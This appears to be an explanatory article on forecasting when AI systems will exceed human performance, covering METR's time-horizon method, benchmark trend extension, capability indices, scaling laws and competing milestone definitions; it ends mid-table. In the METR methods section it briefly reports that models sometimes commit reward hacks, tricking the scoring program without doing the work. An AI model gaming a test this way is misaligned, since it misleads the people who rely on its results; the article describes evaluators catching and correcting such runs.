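# When AI systems will exceed human performance: forecasts for cyber-offence, persuasion, audiovisual generation and self-improvement

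## What does it mean for AI to exceed human performance?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will be able to do particular things. Many of its best-known questions are about when AI will match or exceed human performance at tasks such as writing software, making a film or doing an office job. Forecasters answer them by extending measured trends, surveying researchers and building mathematical models of AI development. AI systems have already outperformed some people at some tasks, so much of the debate is now about which people and which tasks they will surpass next.

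Most of these systems are *models*, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text, images or other data and then produce such material on request. An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Each attempt has a *token budget*, a limit on how much text the model may read and write (a token is a word or a piece of one). The budget is a rough measure of the computing used in the attempt. It affects any comparison with people because a model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, at a higher price.

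Researchers measure models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. To compare a model with people, they also need a *human baseline*, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) obtained their baseline by timing people with relevant expertise. They used those times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

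Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, it has reached *saturation* and no longer separates them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. It also warns of contamination, where test material turns up in the data models learn from and inflates their scores. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed*, a discussion at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker argues that new benchmarks cost more to make as AI masters harder tasks, though he suspects that the answers will be worth the money. Saturation makes forecasting harder because the trend in scores stops near the maximum and doesn't show how far models' abilities have gone beyond the test.

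Forecasters pay particular attention to four abilities, mainly because of the harm or upheaval they could bring. Cyber-offence, the ability to break into computer systems, could let an AI do serious damage even if it fell well short of people in general, which is why several leading AI companies tie stricter safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities. Persuasion matters because a system that reliably changes minds could shift public opinion on a large scale. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 79% of the researchers who rated this prospect called it a substantial or extreme concern. Audiovisual generation, the production of images, sound and video, makes it easier to spread false information through deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people), and 86% of the same group expressed the same level of concern about this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*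 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, could pack decades of progress into years if each advance hastened the next. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

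### Five choices behind the phrase

The claim that an AI system "exceeds human performance" in any of these areas is incomplete without details of which people it outperformed, on which tasks, with what help on either side, how reliably, and at what cost and speed.

Whether an AI system exceeds human performance depends on which humans it is compared with. Most adults cannot break into a company's network. A model that succeeds one time in ten is therefore better than the general public, but it may be worse than a competent professional and even further behind the best experts, or a team of them that divides the work. Published standards vary just as much. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the well-educated adult as its standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. It divides human cognition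 into ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception, and tests AI on each with adapted psychological tests. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, scored 57% overall, and long-term memory was one of the weak points of systems at that time. A forecaster who cares about jobs will want to compare AI with professionals instead, because employers hire people for specific occupations, such as accounting or network engineering.

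The answer also depends on the task, since the same model can be strong at one kind of work and weak at another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research for Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models' weakness at judgement is probably partly due to their training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest where a computer can check success.

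It is easy to overlook the help that people and models receive, because at work they seldom compete one against one. In Sarma and colleagues' review, for example, language models wrote most of the text from outlines, while the researchers set the direction, removed citations to papers that did not exist, separated concepts that the models had confused, and checked every reference. The finished review therefore doesn't show whether a model alone would have matched an analyst alone. A fair comparison has to specify the tools, hints and supervision that the model gets and whether the person may use AI, because a model can outperform an unaided expert but do worse than the same expert using a model.

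The comparison also depends on reliability, which covers both how often a system succeeds and how good the work must be to count as a success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on AI output for over 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. The study counted work of "minimally sufficient" quality as a success, which is a fair test of whether the output is usable but a weak test of whether it is as good as an expert's. A 70% success rate is also too low for some jobs. Errors add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, completes all ten only about 60% of the time. People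 make mistakes too, so AI reliability should be compared with the measured human rate, not with perfection.

### Cost per success

The remaining considerations, cost and speed, depend heavily on how reliable the system is. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task, at $20 per attempt, while a professional does it dependably for $300. The model needs on average 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts for each success.

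If a computer can check immediately and for free whether the result works, one success costs $20/0.3, or about $67, and the model is much cheaper than the professional. Now suppose that the model is just as able, but an expert has to inspect every attempt at $100 a time. Each attempt then costs $120 and each success costs $120/0.3, or $400, so the professional is cheaper.

More generally, a success costs (*a* + *c*)/*p*, where *a* is the price of an attempt, *c* the price of checking it and *p* the chance that it succeeds. With the figures above, the model and the professional break even when checking costs $70. If checking stays at $100, the model needs a success rate of 40% to match the professional. Cheaper computing would not close the gap at a 30% success rate, because even if attempts were free, a success would still cost 100/0.3, or about $333.

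This arithmetic assumes that failed attempts do no damage and that every new attempt at the same task has the same 30% chance of success. The second assumption is often doubtful. A model that averages 30% on a benchmark might have a 30% chance at every task, or it might always succeed at three tasks in ten and never at the other seven, in which case repeating the seven won't help. If both assumptions hold and checking is free, repetition makes up for unreliability. Ten attempts cost $200 and have about a 97% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Copies of a model can run in parallel, so all ten attempts may take no longer than one.

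### Three definitions of a broad milestone

Forecasters also ask about milestones much broader than any single task, and question writers settle the same choices differently.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys of AI researchers in which the main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

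The Forecasting Research Institute organises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, so it does not rise if people later get better at their jobs, perhaps with the help of AI.

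The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as a milestone, alongside narrower ones for the automation of coding and AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) briefly define TED-AI as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they equate it with the ability to automate all white-collar work. Sarma and colleagues give a fuller wording, in which the tasks are cognitive and include adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

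| | HLMI | AGI in the LEAP panel | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to beat | "Human workers", with no level of skill given | Professionals at the 90th percentile, as of 2025 | Top human experts |
| Tasks | Every task, with no exception for manual work | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Cost | Lower than human workers | At most five times human labour | No limit in the short definition |
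| Availability | Feasible; nobody need have adopted it | Commercially available | No requirement in the short definition |

None of the three short definitions gives a success rate.

A system that outperformed the best experts at every desk job, but cost twenty times as much as they do and existed only inside the company that built it, would be TED-AI by the short definition. It would not be AGI in the LEAP panel's sense, because it would be too expensive and not on sale. It would not be HLMI either, because human workers would be cheaper and it could not do physical jobs such as bricklaying. A commercial product that beat 90th-percentile professionals at nine desk tasks in ten, for three times their pay, would meet only the LEAP definition. Three forecasters could therefore agree about everything that will happen and still give three different years, so a forecast date can be interpreted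 only alongside its definition.

The same name can refer to different milestones. Sarma and colleagues use "HLMI" in their summary for machines that outperform people at every task, but in their chapter on definitions for systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The second definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and is far easier to meet. It is the one they mean when they write that TED-AI is more demanding than HLMI. Against the definition that Grace and colleagues used, that ranking is doubtful, because TED-AI leaves out manual work and need not be cheap. The Forecasting Research Institute's page also describes one milestone in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile standard, while a footnote requires beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Small differences in wording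 can change forecasts a great deal. In Grace and colleagues' survey, researchers' answers about HLMI and about the automation of all occupations were more than sixty years apart, although the two milestones sound nearly equivalent.

It can also be unclear which event a forecast date refers to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it has measurable effects on the economy or on security. The gaps between them can be long. American factories saw sector-wide productivity gains two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so such long lags may not recur. Still, an AI researcher who expects AGI soon and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs until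 much later may both be right.

Someone also has to judge when AI has reached the milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI, as defined, exists. They were therefore forecasting a majority opinion, which could form well after the first system meets the definition.

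## How does the time-horizon method measure progress?

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Forecasters can track this single number over the years without first agreeing on what general intelligence is. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly.

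A time horizon in hours also has no maximum, unlike a percentage score. When models can solve nearly every task in the set, METR can add longer tasks and keep measuring in the same unit.

### From tasks to a success curve

METR begins by building tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 of these tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The easiest involve little more than looking up a fact, harder ones include training a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories), and the longest take people about 30 hours. A long task has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its long tasks are typically more like debugging a complex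 system where each fix exposes another fault.

Next, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. A task typically gets about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than the ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half.

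METR then runs each model on each task, currently six times, with limits on time and tokens. Staff check whether the token limit was high enough. They also look for *reward hacks*, runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and correct those scores.

Each model now has a long list of successes and failures, each paired with a human time. METR fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

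P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here P(success) is the predicted chance that the model completes a task, *t* is the time the task takes people, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. The positive number β sets how steeply P(success) falls as tasks get longer, log is the natural logarithm, and exp is its inverse, the exponential function. The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that best match the model's record. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so that these families don't dominate the result.

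If a task takes people exactly *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and since exp(0) is 1, the predicted chance of success is 1/2. Because the formula uses logarithms, the ratio between two task lengths determines how much the odds of success change. Going from one hour to two reduces the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A success rate of 80% means four successes for every failure, so setting P(success) to 0.8 gives (*h*/*t*)^β = 4. Solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

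METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, gives both figures. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% horizon, which makes β about 0.815. With that value, the formula gives GPT-5 a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance for an eight-hour one. Success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, so a task must be much shorter to raise the chance from 50% to 80%. If β were 2, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be half the 50% horizon, or about 69 minutes.

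The same calculation puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

Even the 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limitations that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its top and bottom ends separately. Suppose a new version of GPT-5 did better on very long tasks, and the fitted curve became flatter, with *h* at 200 minutes and β at 0.6. The model's 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to 20, even if it had become no worse at short tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) argues that the published 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

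The 50% is also an average across tasks, many of which a model either always or never completes. On tasks that take people from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's repeated attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore succeeds less often than the model's average success rate suggests.

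### From seven months to 3.6

To measure progress over time, METR then takes the models that had the longest horizon when they came out, plots the logarithm of that horizon against release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

For example, in its January 2026 figures, METR estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. The horizon grew by a factor of 5.3, or about 2.4 doublings, so it doubled roughly every 3.7 months.

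*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the March 2025 paper that introduced the method, found a much slower pace over a longer period. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, reaching about an hour by the end. METR found that this exponential trend matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic trend, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date.

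In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and gave new estimates for 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. It was 131 days when measured from 2023 and 89 days when measured from 2024.

Part of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper although the models hadn't changed. But the old tasks also show a speed-up, with a doubling time of 196 days from 2019, 165 from 2023 and 109 from 2024.

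Kinniment and colleagues published the latest figures on 20 November 2026, using new and harder tasks. They found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold if they doubled every seven months. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

The new doubling time is about 110 days. That is much shorter than in the original trend but no shorter than the 89 days METR had already found for the period since 2024, so it isn't evidence that progress sped up again during 2026. The 27-hour horizon also can't safely be compared directly with older ones. A rise from one hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in late 2026 would mean one doubling about every four months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and January's revision had already changed some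 models' horizons by half even though the models themselves hadn't changed.

### Where the errors come from

Long tasks are scarce, and for most of them there is no reliable measure of how long people take. In the January set, 31 of the 228 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while testing that the task worked. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks in the whole set have such a substitute value, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

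Collecting better human timings would be expensive. Timing four people on each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The lengths of the newest tasks also seem to be estimates, since Newsroom America describes the November additions as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original tasks.

The shortage of long tasks matters most for the best models. If a model succeeds at nearly every task of up to eight hours, the estimate of where its success rate drops to 50% depends on a handful of longer tasks, and a different result on one or two of them can change the estimate a lot.

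METR shows this uncertainty by recalculating each horizon many times from random resamples of the tasks and runs. Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon had a 95% interval from just under three hours to just over twelve. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

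Analytical choices also affect the results more when a set of tasks is nearly saturated. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting the mistake reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

These intervals still treat every human time as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on 29 November, dropped that assumption. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. If METR's human times are systematically wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon shifts up or down by a factor of 2.3. The true horizon for November's best result could then be anywhere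 from about 12 to 62 hours.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would double, but the time between doublings would not change.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR's strongest professionals may have worked on its hardest tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Those professionals would have finished sooner than typical ones, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. This would understate recent models' horizons more than older models', and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

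Other problems with the human times have opposite effects. METR's average leaves out people who tried and failed, which probably makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis. But METR thinks its recorded times are probably too long for someone doing similar work in an ordinary job, because the people it hires start each task without background knowledge, like a new employee or a freelance contractor. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to less than two hours' work for someone who knows the project well.

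Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting. The curve showed that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

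This mostly affects the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The old and new methods nearly agree for the strongest models. The statisticians also calculated an ability score for each system from all its results. When rescaled, these scores almost reproduced METR's chart. That is good evidence that the chart tracks a real rise in ability on these tasks, even if "hours" is a less uniform unit than it sounds.

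### Extending the line

If growth stays exponential, future horizons follow from a short formula:

*H* = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*D*)

*H*₀ is the starting horizon, here 27 hours in November 2026, and *H* is the horizon after *t* months. *D* is the doubling time in months, and *t* is calendar time, not task length. The wait for a given horizon is therefore *D* times the number of doublings needed to reach it.

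A working month of 167 hours is about 6.2 times the starting horizon of 27 hours, so reaching it takes 2.6 doublings, or nine and a half months at a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working year of 2,000 hours is 74 times the starting horizon and takes 6.2 doublings.

| Horizon at 50% success | Doublings from 27 hours | Date if *D* = 3.6 months | Date if *D* = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | About September 2027 | About June 2028 |
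| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | About autumn 2028 | About mid-2030 |

These dates show what follows if the doubling time stays constant. They aren't predictions, because past data can't establish that it will. Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's January data, and they fit about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

For a forecast several years ahead, an accurate doubling time is more useful than an exact measure of how good today's models are. If the 27-hour estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.3, every date moves by 1.2 doublings, or just over four months at the faster pace. The working month would then arrive between late April 2027 and mid-January 2028. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast, because it applies to every doubling. Using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 3.6 delays the working month by about nine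 months and the working year by about 21.

Reaching a given horizon at 80% reliability would take longer than at 50%. If future models' curves were as steep as GPT-5's, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. Closing a gap of that size takes another two and a half doublings, so even at the faster pace the 80% horizon would not reach a working month until about May 2028.

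A doubling may also mean something different at those lengths. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten out again for tasks longer than those in the January set, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise more steeply. Flattening could make horizons rise quickly with little real improvement in the models, while a steeper rise in difficulty could make horizons stall even as the models kept improving.

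A model that reached 167 hours would not necessarily be able to do a month's work in every office job. METR's tasks are mainly technical and have clear instructions, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so researchers have to measure other fields, such as breaking into computer networks, separately. The method may also not work well in some fields. How long a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success on METR's video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues found the same weakness across a broad range of ordinary work tasks.

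## What other methods turn past progress into a date?

The time-horizon method needs reliable data on how long its tasks take humans. Other methods start instead from test scores, the computing used to train models, or people's judgement. Each method projects a quantity forward until it reaches a value that represents the milestone, and that value is often harder to choose than the quantity.

### Extending a benchmark score

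The simplest approach is to plot the best score on one benchmark over time and extend the trend until it reaches the human baseline. Scores tend to follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while almost every question is too hard, rise quickly as models start to solve the questions of medium difficulty, and level off when few unsolved questions are left. A straight line is a poor choice because it eventually passes 100%.

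Forecasters straighten this curve by converting each score *p* to log-odds:

log-odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

When a score rises from 2% to 4%, its odds rise from about 0.020 (2 to 98) to about 0.042. The odds slightly more than double, which adds 0.71 to the log-odds. The same step takes a score from 10% to about 18.5%, or from 96% to 98%. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that his forecasts were too slow partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20% (roughly the 18.5% above), rather than one from 10% to 12%.

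Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 10% last year and is 30% now, and human experts score 85%. The log-odds rose by 1.35. If they rise by the same amount every year, the next scores will be 62%, 86% and 96%, so models will match the experts in just under two years. If the score instead rises in a straight line, the next scores will be 50%, 70% and 90%, and models will match the experts in just under three years.

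The method breaks down when scores are close to 0% or 100%. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds of a model that had 50 right, but 0.70 to those of a model that had 98 right. A lucky guess can therefore look like a large advance. Faulty questions also lower the highest achievable score. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) sets full marks on the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym at 95%, because about 5% of its tasks have descriptions that are too vague. Once models reach the maximum, the benchmark can no longer track progress, and scores on a harder replacement are in different units.

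### Joining benchmarks into one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a composite of 41 benchmarks, joins these short series together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. It treats each score as the result of three unknown numbers:

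expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how fast scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that are equally difficult but have different slopes. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but over a narrower range.

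Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Assume for simplicity that an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the hard one, which puts it 10 points below the hard benchmark's difficulty. The hard benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the easy one. If model C scores 50% on the hard one, it is 30 points above A.

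In practice the slopes are unknown too, and different chains of comparison give different results. Epoch AI's software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for the values that best fit the whole table of scores. It uses no information about release dates or computing, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 has no meaning on its own, but Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though its effects may differ. When the index was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, but this is an observed correlation and could change.

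The index also averages across different abilities, so the choice of benchmarks affects the result. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Anthropic has its own version of the index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that this version contains more coding and agent tasks, while advances in mathematics have more influence on Epoch AI's. More importantly, the ECI is built only from models' scores, so no point on the scale marks human level and a forecaster has to link it to something else.

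Ho and colleagues linked the capability scale to time horizons. The best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, or roughly 13 points on today's scale. Extending that trend for three years gave a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Such a forecast goes wrong when the trend changes. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' procedure for detecting changes of pace usually caught a doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the cases where nothing had changed.

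### Computing power and loss

Another family of methods starts from what developers put into a model. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of 1/2, its loss would be log 2, or about 0.69, and at 1/4 the loss would be twice that. Perplexity is another way to express loss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this kind of prediction is key to understanding advances in AI.

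Loss falls with computation in a regular way, which researchers describe with scaling laws such as:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *F*^(−*b*)

*L* is the loss, *F* is the number of calculations used in training, and *E* is a floor that more computation can't lower. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and *b* from smaller training runs, so a company can estimate a large model's loss before training it. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation removes about 11% of the remaining loss above the floor.

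Models with about the same loss can differ in capability, so a forecast of loss is not enough to predict what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (oaoage, 2026, *Anthropic の研究*).

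According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone who judged progress by loss alone would have missed most of it. Loss has since become informative again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. But even a perfect forecast of the loss would not tell us which abilities come with it. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

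Many forecasters work with *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as last year, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for each result to a sixth of what it was, its effective compute has grown 24-fold.

The adjustment for algorithms is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues first measured how capability rose with computation within three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained with one recipe at several sizes. They then attributed the rest of the progress among leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

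That range greatly affects the forecast date. Suppose a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and physical computation grows fourfold a year. The wait is 6.6 years if algorithms don't improve, 2.9 years if they add a sixfold gain a year, and 1.7 years if they add a fiftyfold gain a year.

The 10,000 in this example is invented, and real forecasts have to estimate that number. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding in three ways: from time horizons, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The resulting dates are similar, which is mildly reassuring, but all three estimates go into the same model of AI development, so an error in that model could shift every date together.

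An older approach took the threshold from biology. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft report built on "biological anchors". One of the lowest was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years). The highest was all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra weighted each anchor and estimated when a developer could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date for AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

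Companies had already trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations by 2023, and no such transformation followed. The anchors also span 17 powers of ten, so even if effective compute grew 24-fold every year, it would take about 12 years to get from the lowest to the highest.

Cotra's recent forecasts are about time horizons instead. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% horizon on software tasks to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

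Cotra also questions whether the horizon has to keep growing. Most software projects that take months can be split into pieces of a few weeks, so agents that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing up the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly could take two months. If it did work, agents could automate large projects with a horizon much shorter than a working year.

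### What judgement adds

Trends can't show whether a new obstacle is coming or which threshold matters, so forecasters also ask people. A survey can reach thousands of researchers, including many with direct knowledge of the technology, but most of them answer quickly. A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, often about events only a year or two away, so its organisers can check who was right. Prediction markets and forecasting websites update whenever news arrives and reward accuracy, although a reward is weak motivation if the question won't be settled for twenty years. Scenarios describe a sequence of events in detail, which exposes steps that don't fit together and helps governments prepare, but the detail doesn't make the sequence more probable. Sarma and colleagues warn that AGI forecasting has few settled questions on which to test anyone's accuracy. They consider the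 shift towards earlier dates across several methods stronger evidence than the result of any one method. That evidence is probably weaker than it looks, because survey respondents, panellists and modellers all see the same charts.

### Coverage of the four abilities

These methods work best where researchers have repeated the same measurement for years, and the four abilities differ widely in this respect.

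| | Measurements over time | Main ways to reach a date | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Time horizons, ECI, loss, speed-up of programmers | Trend extension, effective-compute models, surveys and panels | Deciding what level amounts to automated research |
| Cyber-offence | Cyber time horizons, Cyber ECI | Trend extension | Benchmarks saturate quickly |
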